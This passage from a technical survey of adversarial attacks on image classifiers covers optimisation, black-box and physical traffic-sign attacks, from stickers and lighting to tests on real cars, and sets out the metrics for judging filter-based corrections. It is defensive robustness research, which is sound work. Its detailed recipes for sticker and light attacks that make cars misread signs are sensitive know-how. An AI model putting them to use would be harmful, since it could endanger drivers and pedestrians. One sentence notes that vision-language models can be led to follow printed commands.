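‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ), where h = max(highest other logit − z_t, −κ)

The first term measures distortion and the second penalises failure. Suppose κ is zero, the target's logit is 4 and the highest other logit is 7. The penalty is then 3, and the search changes the pixels to reduce it. Once the target has the highest logit, the penalty is zero and the search only reduces the distortion.

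The constant c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation small and making the attack succeed. On digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. When they compared penalty functions, they tried 20 values of c per image, with 10,000 gradient steps for each. To keep every pixel valid, they write its new value as ½(tanh v + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over v.

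In the Carlini-Wagner attack, κ (kappa) sets how far the target's logit must lead, which affects how easily a filter can restore the right label. With κ = 0, the search can end just past the boundary, where a small disturbance from the filter may be enough. With κ = 5, it continues until the target's logit leads by 5, which takes a larger perturbation but leaves a margin. Reported success against the attack is therefore hard to interpret if κ isn't given.

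Carlini and Wagner report that their attack on a CIFAR-10 network produced perturbations with an average L2 size of 0.17 for the easiest target class, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. The average was 0.33 for random targets and 0.51 for the hardest.

The L∞ attack needed a different method because penalising only the largest change makes the search oscillate. Lowering one pixel's change makes another pixel's the largest. The attack instead penalises every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time all changes fall below it.

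Other attacks use the same trade-off to control more of the output. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that chooses the k highest-ranked labels and their order, leaving out the correct one. It sets target probabilities for the network's output, then minimises the gap between these and the actual ones, plus a penalty on the perturbation's size. With k = 5, the correct label is not among the top five, so a filter that removes only the first wrong label may move another wrong one into first place.

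### A few strongly changed pixels

The three-pixel example has a different cheapest solution under each measure. The table gives the change, in grey levels, that just reaches the boundary.

| Measure to minimise | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | −4.25 | +4.25 | −4.25 |
| L2 | −5.5 | +1.8 | −3.6 |
| L0 | −8.5 | 0 | 0 |

Finding the best L0 solution is harder in a real image because the attacker has to decide which pixels to change as well as how much to change them. The attacker can't get this directly from the gradient, because the number of changed pixels changes in whole steps.

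The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), adds pixels one at a time. It computes two slopes for each pixel: a, the effect of brightening it on the target class's output, and b, the combined effect on all other classes. The pixel's score is

S = a · |b| if a is positive and b is negative, and 0 otherwise.

If brightening a pixel raises the target class's output by 0.5 per unit and lowers the other classes' combined output by 0.3, JSMA gives the pixel a score of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A pixel that raises the target's output by 0.9 gets a score of zero if it also raises the combined output of the other classes. JSMA changes the highest-scoring pixel by a large fixed amount, recomputes the scores, and repeats until the label changes or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

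Carlini and Wagner tested a common version of JSMA that scores pairs of pixel values. An ImageNet picture for Inception v3 has 268,203 of these values, so each step would have to check about 2³⁶ pairs, and they recorded the attack as failing on ImageNet.

Their own L0 attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel free to change. It runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the result, restores that pixel's original value and freezes it. It repeats these steps until the L2 attack can no longer find a solution. For random targets on CIFAR-10, it changed 13 pixels on average, compared with 58 for JSMA. On ImageNet, it changed 410 pixels (about 0.5% of the image) for a random target and 5,200 for the least likely class.

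Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, limited the attacker to changing a single pixel. They used differential evolution, a trial-and-error search that needs only the network's output probabilities. Each candidate change has five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The search starts with 400 random candidates and creates 400 new ones per round by combining existing ones. A new candidate replaces its predecessor if it does more to fool the network, and the search runs for up to 100 rounds.

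In the best-known result, altering one pixel changed the label of 64% to 73% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network. Those images came from a version of the dataset on the competition site Kaggle, with added blur, rotations and bad pixels, and they included some that the networks already mislabelled. On the original CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 23% to 35% of the images that the networks had labelled correctly. These are the relevant figures for correction, because filtering can restore the right label only if the network gave it before the attack. On 150 ImageNet images, the success rate was 16%.

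Su and colleagues show that a large change to a single pixel can change an image's label, which supports their argument that an error doesn't require thousands of small changes to add up. The attack failed on most of the original CIFAR-10 images, however. The change averaged 123 to 158 grey levels per colour value, and the pixel stands out from its neighbours, which is the kind of defect median filters were designed to remove.

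An attacker can also obtain a sparse perturbation by limiting the sum of the absolute changes, known as the L1 size. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compares search methods under different limits and notes that L1 limits tend to give sparse perturbations while L∞ limits give dense ones. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that change pixels in groups, and others that limit both the number of pixels changed and the size of each change. A group that fills most of a filter's window should be harder to remove than isolated dots, because the window then holds few original values.

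### Cost, success and distortion compared

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, JSMA and the three Carlini-Wagner attacks on the same images and computer. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the first 100 test images that the network labelled correctly. The L∞ and L2 sizes are measured on pixel values from 0 to 1. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool could cause any error, whereas the others had to produce the next label in the class list.

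| Attack | Seconds per image | Success | L∞ | L2 | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02 | 85% | 0.016 | 0.863 | 99.7% |
| BIM | 0.2 | 92% | 0.008 | 0.368 | 99.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 225 | 100% | 0.012 | 0.446 | 99.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.4 | 98% | 0.028 | 0.235 | 99.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 10.4 | 100% | 0.034 | 0.288 | 76.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 367 | 100% | 0.650 | 2.103 | 1.9% |
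| JSMA | 8.4 | 100% | 0.896 | 4.954 | 7.9% |

FGSM changed nearly every pixel, but by at most 0.016, or about 4 grey levels. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack changed only about 2% of the pixels, or roughly 20 of the 1,024, but its largest change averaged 0.65, or 166 grey levels. Its perturbation was more than twice as large as FGSM's in L2 norm.

The L2 column also shows how close an L∞ attack comes to changing every value by the full limit. For FGSM, changing all 3,072 values by 0.016 would give an L2 size of 0.016 × √3,072 ≈ 0.89, close to the measured 0.863. For BIM, the maximum is about 0.44 and the measured size was 0.368, so many values changed by less than the limit.

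These figures can't be used to rank the attacks. BIM succeeded more often than FGSM with half the ε, so the success rates understate the gap between them. DeepFool's perturbations have a smaller L2 size than those of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack because DeepFool could choose the easiest wrong label. The success rates also depend on the images. FGSM fooled the digit network on only 46% of images at a limit of 0.302, but it fooled the ImageNet network on 99% at 0.008.

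The running times are dated because they come from a 2017 desktop computer with one graphics card, but the ratios are still informative. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack took about 18,000 times as long as FGSM. Carlini and Wagner had written that no attack took longer than a few minutes per image, but Xu and colleagues measured 10 to 16 minutes for the L0 attack on ImageNet. That is easily practical for an attacker preparing one picture, but often not for a researcher testing a filter on thousands of images, which helps explain why Xu and colleagues used only 100 images per collection.

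### Attacks without access to the model

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a substitute model without access to the target's training data, using only the labels that the target returned:

1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. Send them to the target model and record its labels.
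3. Train the substitute on these images and labels.
4. Make a new version of each image by moving its pixels in the direction that most changes the substitute's output for that label. Add the new images to the set and return to step 2.

The new images help the substitute learn the target's boundaries. The set doubles in every round, so 100 handwritten digits become 6,400 images after six rounds.

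Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. They fooled it on 84.24% of the images by using FGSM on a substitute whose training began with 150 standard test digits. When they began instead with 100 digits they drew themselves, they fooled it on 78.72%, even though this substitute labelled only 67% of ordinary digits correctly. A substitute needs decision boundaries similar to the target's, but it can have these without being accurate. The perturbations were large, with an ε of 0.3, or about 76 grey levels.

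They also tested a GTSRB classifier they had trained themselves. Perturbations from three substitutes fooled it on 64% to 69% of sign images, again with ε = 0.3. This ε does not convert directly into grey levels, because they had rescaled the sign images by their standard deviation.

A transferred perturbation has the pattern of the attack that made it, so FGSM on a substitute model still leaves a dense grain. Attacks that query the target directly leave other patterns. Score-based attacks use the class probabilities or logits the model returns. Early versions estimated the gradient from these outputs, which takes many queries for an image with thousands of pixel values.

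The Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating the gradient. Its L∞ version first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide, each randomly +ε or −ε in each colour. It then repeatedly picks a random square and sets the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε, again separately for each colour. The attack keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the next most likely class, and discards it otherwise. The squares start large and become smaller over a budget of, for example, 10,000 queries.

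On ImageNet networks, the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier L∞ method. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it sometimes beat white-box attacks on standard benchmarks. One reason is gradient masking, where a defence hides or distorts the gradients that PGD uses but leaves the classifier just as easy to fool. Random search is unaffected because it only checks whether each change helped.

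The squares are also hard to remove with smoothing filters. A median or averaging filter leaves a uniform shift in place wherever its window lies inside a square, so it can weaken the shift only near the square's edges.

Decision-based attacks use only the model's predicted label. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts from an image that the model labels wrongly and moves it towards the original. It tries small random steps along the boundary between right and wrong labels, rejects any that restore the right label, and adjusts the step size as it goes. The final perturbations were about as small as those from gradient-based attacks.

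### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools the classifier on most images to which the attacker adds it. The usual algorithm starts with an empty pattern and goes through a set of sample images. Whenever the current pattern doesn't fool the classifier on an image, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that does, adds it to the pattern and projects the result back inside the size limit. It makes further passes until the pattern fools the classifier on a chosen share of the samples.

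The search is slow, but the attacker runs it only once. After that, attacking a new image only requires adding the pattern to it, which is fast enough for live video. Su and colleagues say universal perturbations are far more effective than random ones, which they take as a sign that the boundaries near different images have similar shapes. Like an FGSM perturbation, the pattern changes every pixel.

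### AutoAttack, the standard test suite

A weak or badly tuned attack makes a defence look strong. PGD with too few steps or an unsuitable step size can leave many images correctly labelled that a better search would flip. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, reduces this risk by running four attacks with fixed settings, so that the tester chooses little more than the type of limit and ε:

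- PGD with an automatic step size, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
- The same search aimed at specific wrong labels, using a loss based on differences between logits.
- FAB, a smallest-change attack.
- The Square Attack.

AutoAttack's second loss avoids a numerical problem with cross-entropy. If the correct class's logit is 50 higher than any other, its probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the cross-entropy loss to zero, and the gradient vanishes. The second loss divides this lead by another difference between logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the loss.

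FAB, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), works much like DeepFool but can also restart from random points near the original image. Each restart begins half as far from the original as the best solution so far. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. Suppose PGD flips 40 out of 100 correctly labelled images and the Square Attack flips 35, including 10 that PGD did not. At most 50 images then remain correct, fewer than under either attack alone. The measured robust accuracy is still an upper limit, since a fifth attack might flip more images.

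AutoAttack is still a static attack when researchers run it on the bare classifier, however strong its components are. If they run it on the filter and classifier together, a filter that disrupts the gradients may weaken every component except the Square Attack.

AutoAttack also gives a result for only one ε at a time. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) instead uses smallest-change attacks to draw a curve of robustness against perturbation size. Each attack returns a distance at least as large as the true minimum, so keeping the shortest distance found by several attacks for each image gives a tighter estimate. Some runs target a particular label only to guide the search, and reaching any wrong label counts as a success.

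## Attacks on traffic-sign models

Traffic signs are easy to classify. GTSRB has far fewer classes than ImageNet, and each sign has a standard shape, a few flat colours and a large symbol. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues trained two networks for *DARTS* (2018), a study of attacks on sign recognition, and both labelled more than 98% of the GTSRB test images correctly. But the remaining errors can be dangerous, because a car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit may drive through a junction without slowing down.

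Perturbations are hard to hide on traffic signs because the designs are plain. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues give the example of a small red circle on a white background. A viewer notices it at once, even though its L2 size can be smaller than that of a pale grey circle that hardly anyone would see.

A sign classifier usually works on a small crop. A detector finds the sign in the camera frame, and the system cuts it out and resizes it. In Sitawarin and colleagues' system, the detector looks for circles and the classifier receives crops of 32 × 32 pixels. The classifier gives every crop one of its 43 labels, even if the crop shows a shop logo. The system discards labels with low confidence, but an attacker can raise the confidence.

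### Changing the image or changing the sign

A pixel-level attack, like the algorithms in the previous section, alters a stored image or the data on its way from the camera to the classifier. To do this to a moving car, an attacker would have to break into its electronics. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, treats intercepting data in transit as a separate type of attack from feeding the model a misleading input.

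Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, consider a different attacker more realistic, one who cannot touch the car's systems but can reach the sign. This attacker faces several problems that a pixel-level attacker does not:

- The distance, angle and lighting change as the car approaches.
- The attacker can change the sign but not the background, which most pixel-level attacks also alter.
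- A camera may not register a very faint change.
- A printer cannot reproduce every colour exactly.

### One pattern for many views

The usual solution is expectation over transformation, which optimises a single pattern for its average effect over many views of the object. Eykholt and colleagues' version, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), looks for the pattern δ that minimises

λ · size(M·δ) + NPS + average over views i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), t)

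Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign taken from a different position or in different light. The mask M is 1 where the attacker may put a sticker and 0 elsewhere. Tᵢ shifts, rotates and scales the perturbation to match the sign's position in picture i. J is the loss on the target label t, and λ sets the penalty for a large perturbation.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. For each colour in the pattern, the attacker multiplies that colour's distances from all the printable colours. If the colour is printable, one distance is zero, so the product is zero.

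This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of averaging. Pattern A has a loss of 0.1 from straight ahead but 3.0 from each of two other positions, while pattern B has a loss of 0.8 from all three. Minimising the loss for the straight-ahead view alone would favour A, which gives the target label a probability of 90% from there but only 5% from the other positions. Minimising the average loss over all three views favours B, because its average is 0.8 and A's is 2.03. B gives the target label a probability of 45% from every position, which is often enough to make that label the top prediction when the remaining probability is spread over many classes.

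The views can be photographed or generated by computer. Eykholt and colleagues combined photographs of signs with artificial crops and changes in brightness. Sitawarin and colleagues started from a single image and randomly varied its perspective, brightness and size. Morgulis and colleagues generated 32 new views at every step, so a run of 3,000 steps covered 96,000 views.

The attacker can also use RP2 to decide where to put the stickers. A first run allows changes anywhere on the sign but penalises their L1 norm, which concentrates them on the most vulnerable areas. The attacker then draws a mask over those areas, perhaps in the shape of graffiti, and runs the attack again with an L2 penalty.

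Physical attacks can't aim for the smallest possible change, because a very faint pattern disappears in printing. Sitawarin and colleagues, and later Morgulis and colleagues, therefore penalized the size of the perturbation only above a set threshold. Morgulis and colleagues still needed fairly strong perturbations, and restricted them to shades of grey so that they looked like wear or sun damage.

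Optimising a perturbation over different views also makes it harder to correct by filtering. Shrinking an image blurs fine detail much as a smoothing filter does, so a pattern optimised to work after resizing already works after some smoothing.

### Stickers, posters and logos

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two of their own networks, LISA-CNN for American signs and GTSRB-CNN for German ones. They replaced the German stop signs in the GTSRB dataset with American ones because they had only American signs for the physical tests. The table shows how often each attack produced the label the attacker wanted.

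| Attack | Network | Wanted label | Lab images | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a stop sign with a subtle pattern | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract-art stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | not tested |
| Poster of a right-turn sign with a faded arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | not tested |
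| Abstract-art stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The lab tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and from straight ahead to 60° to the side. The 100% for the stickers is therefore 15 images out of 15. For the drive-by tests, the researchers filmed the sign with a smartphone fixed to a car, driving towards it from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. LISA-CNN labelled an unaltered stop sign correctly in every frame, so the errors came from the stickers, not from motion or distance.

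These are white-box results, and LISA-CNN was a modest network with 91% accuracy on its ordinary test set. The researchers also cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped the pictures semi-randomly instead, the abstract-art stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. But any wrong label is a safety problem, and LISA-CNN still gave a wrong label 90% of the time and GTSRB-CNN 100%.

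With the stickers on the stop sign, the wrong label's lead over the correct one varied widely. From 5 feet away and 45° to the side, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%. From 30 feet away and straight ahead, the probabilities were 76% and 10%. A small change to the image might restore the right label in the first case, but probably not in the second.

Sitawarin and colleagues extended the attack to objects that are not traffic signs. They altered company logos so that the classifier labelled them as signs, and filled shapes or words on blank discs with adversarial colours. The table gives their white-box results. The simulated views add random changes in perspective, brightness and size.

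| Starting object | Stored image | Simulated views | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign | 54.3% | 36.7% | 92.8% |
| Logo | 85.7% | 65.1% | 52.5% |
| Blank disc | 29.4% | 18.7% | 96.5% |

Selection explains why the blank discs seem to work far better on the road than in simulation. The first two columns cover 180 disc attacks. For the road test, the researchers printed only two examples of each type, chosen because they had done well in simulation. They mounted the signs on a pole and filmed them from a car travelling at about 16 km/h, starting 25 metres away. The drive-by rate also leaves out frames in which the detector did not find a sign. The rate shows that an attacker who can test many designs will find some that work, but it is a poor measure of how well the average design works.

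A logo or a blank disc has no correct traffic-sign label for a filter to restore. At best, the filter can lower the classifier's confidence enough that the system ignores the object.

Sitawarin and colleagues also made lenticular signs, which have a ridged plastic surface that shows different pictures from different heights. A driver might see "no passing" while the camera captures "speed limit 60". The camera's image accurately shows a normal-looking sign, so it contains no adversarial perturbation for a filter to remove.

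### Leaves, shadows, light and edges

An attack can use natural objects such as leaves instead of a computed pattern. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) overlaid pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves on photographs of five American signs. They used a grid search over positions, eight rotations and sizes from 10% to 50% of the sign's area to find the combination that made LISA-CNN most confident in a wrong label.

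The network misclassified 10 of the 15 pairs of sign and leaf. All three leaves changed the label of the merge sign to "pedestrian crossing" with about 97% confidence. None changed the label of the yield sign, and only the maple leaf changed the label of the stop sign, with 59% confidence. The sample is small, with one photograph per sign, and the test did not include leaves on real signs. The leaves covered up to half of a sign, so some of these errors may be ordinary failures to recognize a partly hidden sign.

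Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, used digital changes that imitate shadows, patches of light and obstructions. They tested specialised sign models and general networks on two sign collections, GTSRB and PTSD, and report high success rates for the attacks. Networks with spatial transformers, components that learn to realign the image before classification, resisted best, especially against lighting changes.

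Attackers can also produce such effects with real light. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier classified it as 80 km/h. Another attack, GhostStripe, uses LEDs that flicker too fast for people to see. Many cameras record a picture row by row, so the flicker appears as stripes in the image. A third attack uses reflective patches that show up only in a car's headlights at night.

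Most sticker attacks cover the digits or symbols, which is where drivers look. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, instead put the perturbation in a thin ring around the edge of the sign. A neural network generates the ring, with penalties for colours and textures that differ from the surroundings. The ring covers less than 10% of the pixels on average, and its width is 4% of the image's shorter side.

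On stored images, the attack's best success rates against four networks ranged from 80% to 92%. Ji and colleagues then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15° to either side. The printed signs fooled the network they were made for in 78.3% of cases and three other networks in 43% to 52%. All four networks had labelled the unaltered prints correctly.

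The attack succeeded less often at longer distances, but the angle made little difference. Ji and colleagues suggest that the small prints lost detail at longer range. A sign that fills the width of an A4 page (21 centimetres) looks as large from 1.5 metres as Eykholt and colleagues' 76-centimetre stop sign does from about 5.4 metres. The experiment therefore covers only the last few metres of a car's approach, and the decline within that range is a reason to doubt that the ring would work from 30 metres.

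### What a fooled classifier means for a car

A classifier given a cropped picture of a sign is easier to fool than a detector, which must first find the sign. In 2017, Jiajun Lu and colleagues tested two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' sticker-covered stop signs, and both still recognised them. Those stickers were designed to fool a classifier, so their failure to transfer does not show that detectors are safe. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of RP2 could fool detectors. Gupta and Passerone also describe ShapeShifter, an attack that made a Faster R-CNN detector consistently mistake altered stop signs for other objects.

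Morgulis and colleagues tested a production car's traffic-sign recognition system on a track in the Negev desert. They had no access to its software, so they computed perturbations for speed-limit signs using their own networks. They showed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television screen, photographed them from different positions, and kept about 100 that fooled a separate network in more than 90% of the photographs. They then chose some of these by hand to print.

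About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap, at speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. Some made the sign reader report the wrong speed limit, and others froze it for about a minute. The researchers counted both as successes, but counted the attack as a failure if the car ignored the sign. The 40% applies only to signs that had passed several rounds of selection, but an attacker can select signs in the same way.

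Broader tests gave a much lower success rate. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, drove four recent car models past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs. They used hiding attacks, which succeed when the car misses the sign altogether. They recreated three published attacks, including RP2, and computed each on two public detectors. Not every car reads both kinds of sign, so this gave 30 combinations, each tested three times.

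Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar models. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is high because it counts all sales of five brands, while they tested one car model from each of four brands.

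One possible reason for the low rate is that three of the four cars store the signs they detect. When the researchers showed one of these cars a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, the car still acted on the sign when it reached the sign's location. A hiding attack against such a car must work during the whole approach, because one clear view is enough for the car to store the sign. An appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, needs to work only once.

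Wang and colleagues turn this into a formula. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let p be the attack's success rate in each. Then

hiding attack: pᵐ

appearing attack: 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 80% and five stretches, a hiding attack succeeds 33% of the time and an appearing attack 99.97%. Averaging over all frames would give 80% for both.

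The effect is large because hiding attacks work much less well at some distances along the approach to the sign. In white-box tests on a detector, RP2 hid a printed stop sign in 100% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. Its average over all distances was 56.8%, which falls to 6.6% under the version of the formula that lets the rate vary with distance. For another attack, the rate fell from 87.1% to 45.1%.

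The formula treats each stretch as an independent trial, which is doubtful. The same sticker on the same sign may well succeed in every stretch or fail in every stretch, as the all-or-nothing results on the cars suggest. If so, the formula understates the success of hiding attacks. Memory also can't explain all the failed attacks. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car that the attacks fooled had it. The attacks may transfer poorly to commercial models. The researchers could not inspect the cars' software, so their results do not show whether image filtering played a part.

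An attack that makes a car read a stop sign as "speed limit 45" both hides the real sign and creates a false one. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so their results do not show which reading a car with memory would keep. Even if the car kept the wrong reading, that reading might not determine what it does. Sitawarin and colleagues note that only the camera can read a sign, but that radar, GPS and other sensors may reveal that the reading does not fit the situation.

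### Noise or a visible object

A smoothing filter can remove a perturbation only if the perturbation is small or faint compared with the details of the sign, and most physical attacks produce larger ones. The right-hand column of the table is a judgement based on the shape of each perturbation, not on tests.

| Attack | What the classifier receives | Could smoothing remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD on a stored image | Faint grain over every pixel | Often, at least in part |
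| Subtle poster | Faint pattern, made strong enough to print | Perhaps in part |
| Edge patch | Thin ring around the sign | Only at low resolution |
| LED stripes | Bands across the image | Only if they are narrow |
| Stickers and leaves | Solid patches | No |
| Shadows and reflected light | Broad change in brightness | No |
| Logos and blank discs | A different object | No, and no sign label is correct |
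| Lenticular sign | A normal-looking sign | No |

Whether a median filter can remove the edge patch depends on the image's resolution. In a 32 × 32 pixel crop, a ring 4% as wide as the crop is little more than one pixel wide. It fills about a third of a 3 × 3 window, so the filter, which keeps the middle value in each window, would mostly remove it. Ji and colleagues used 128 × 128 pixel crops, in which the ring is about 5 pixels wide. Removing it would take a window of about 11 × 11 pixels, which would also erase any digit stroke of the same width.

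Solid patches are even harder to filter out. If a sign fills a 32 × 32 crop, the smallest leaf in Etim and Szefer's search covers about 100 pixels, the area of a 10 × 10 block. A 3 × 3 median filter would change only the leaf's edges, as with the blocks that the Square Attack leaves.

Repairing such an image means finding the affected area and replacing it. SafeSign, a defence from *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), does this for patches of light by inpainting, which fills in the area to match its surroundings. Printed commands to a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, are a different problem because the model reads the words correctly and its mistake is following them.

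## How to measure whether a correction works

The shape of a perturbation suggests whether a filter could remove it. To test the filter, researchers have to count how many attacked images regain the correct label and how many unattacked images lose it. They use several measures for this, and the same experiment can look excellent on one and poor on another.

### The measures, with an invented case

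Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attacker then perturbs every image without accounting for the filter, and the classifier mislabels 900 of those 950. Filtering restores the right label on 600 of the 900. Of the 50 images the classifier still labeled correctly after the attack, 45 are still labeled correctly after filtering and 5 are not. The 50 images it originally mislabeled stay mislabeled. With the same filter applied to the unattacked images, the classifier labels 890 of the 1,000 correctly.

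| Measure | Formula | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | unattacked images labelled correctly ÷ all images | 950/1,000 = 95% | 890/1,000 = 89% |
| Robust accuracy | attacked images labelled correctly ÷ all images | 50/1,000 = 5% | (600 + 45)/1,000 = 64.5% |
| Recovery rate | flipped images restored ÷ flipped images | – | 600/900 = 66.7% |
| Attack success rate | images flipped ÷ images right before the attack | 900/950 = 94.7% | 27.5% to 35.5%, depending on the definition |

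The filter corrects two thirds of successful attacks, but it also more than doubles the errors on ordinary images, from 50 to 110, and 355 of the 1,000 attacked images still have a wrong label. Reporting only the recovery rate would leave out both of these problems. The rate would still be 66.7% if the filter had cut clean accuracy to 60%, or if the attack had flipped only nine images and the filter had restored six.

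Kurakin and colleagues defined the recovery rate in 2016 under the name "destruction rate". They count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. This suits static attacks, but the image from an adaptive attack may never fool the classifier without the filter, which leaves no wrong label to correct. Robust accuracy works for both kinds of attack.

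*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so the measured value is only an upper bound. Certified methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value. The 64.5% in the table is an upper bound from one static attack.

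Attack success rate has no single definition. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, define it as one minus robust accuracy, which gives 35.5% with the filter on. This includes the 50 images that were wrong before the attack, and leaving them out gives (950 − 645)/950 = 32.1%. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026), which deals with attacks on a model's stored parameters, counts only the images that the defended model labels correctly when clean. That gives (890 − 645)/890 = 27.5%, assuming that the 645 are all among the 890. This lowest figure leaves out the clean images that the model gets wrong because of the filter.

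Researchers usually count a targeted attack as successful only if the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen label. A filter that changes the output from that label to another wrong one therefore lowers the attack success rate without correcting the classification.

### When an always-on filter pays off

A filter that runs on every image costs accuracy on the clean ones and gains accuracy on the attacked ones. Let c be the clean accuracy lost and g the accuracy gained under attack (g no longer stands for the filter here). If attackers perturb a share p of all incoming images, the filter changes overall accuracy by

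p·g − (1 − p)·c

This is positive only if p is larger than the break-even share

p* = c/(c + g)

In the invented case, c is 95 − 89 = 6 points and g is 64.5 − 5 = 59.5 points, so p* = 6/65.5 = 9.2%. If attackers perturb less than 9.2% of the images, the system makes fewer errors without the filter.

Attacks on most systems are probably much rarer than that. Suppose that attackers perturb 1% of a million images. The filter prevents 5,950 errors on the 10,000 attacked images and causes 59,400 on the other 990,000, or about ten new errors for each one prevented. If attackers perturb one image in 10,000, the filter causes about a thousand new errors for each one prevented. Ignoring how rare attacks are is an example of the base-rate fallacy, one of the pitfalls listed in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020).

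Samsinger and colleagues derived the same threshold for choosing between an ordinary classifier and a hardened one with equal running costs. The threshold was about 17% for a well-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They suggest that a realistic share of attacked images may be as low as 1%, and complain that most papers test only 0% and 100%. The right share depends on the setting. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) describes a defence that its developers tested first with attacks making up half of all queries, and then with no attacks.

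The formula assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is doubtful for traffic signs. If an error under attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold becomes c/(c + kg). With k = 10, it falls from 9.2% to 1.0% in the invented case. An always-on filter can therefore be worth using against rare attacks, but only if the errors they cause are much more harmful than the errors the filter adds.

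The share of attacked images may also depend on the defence. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that attackers may prefer more vulnerable systems, and that an attacker who has found one image that works can send it repeatedly. An average over test images is a poor measure of the risk from such an attacker, who needs only one of the 355 images that the filter fails to correct.

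The gain g is the least certain number in the formula because it depends on accuracy under attack, and a measurement of that is only an upper limit that a stronger attack could lower. Goodfellow calculated a break-even share of about 7.1% for adversarial logit pairing, a training method for ImageNet classifiers, and warned that a smarter attack could change that figure. A month later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released models. The developers had reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attack at ε = 16/255. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly, and with up to 1,000 steps it was 0.6%. The developers replied that their figure came from different, unreleased models. For the released models, hardly any gain is left, so the break-even share approaches 100%.

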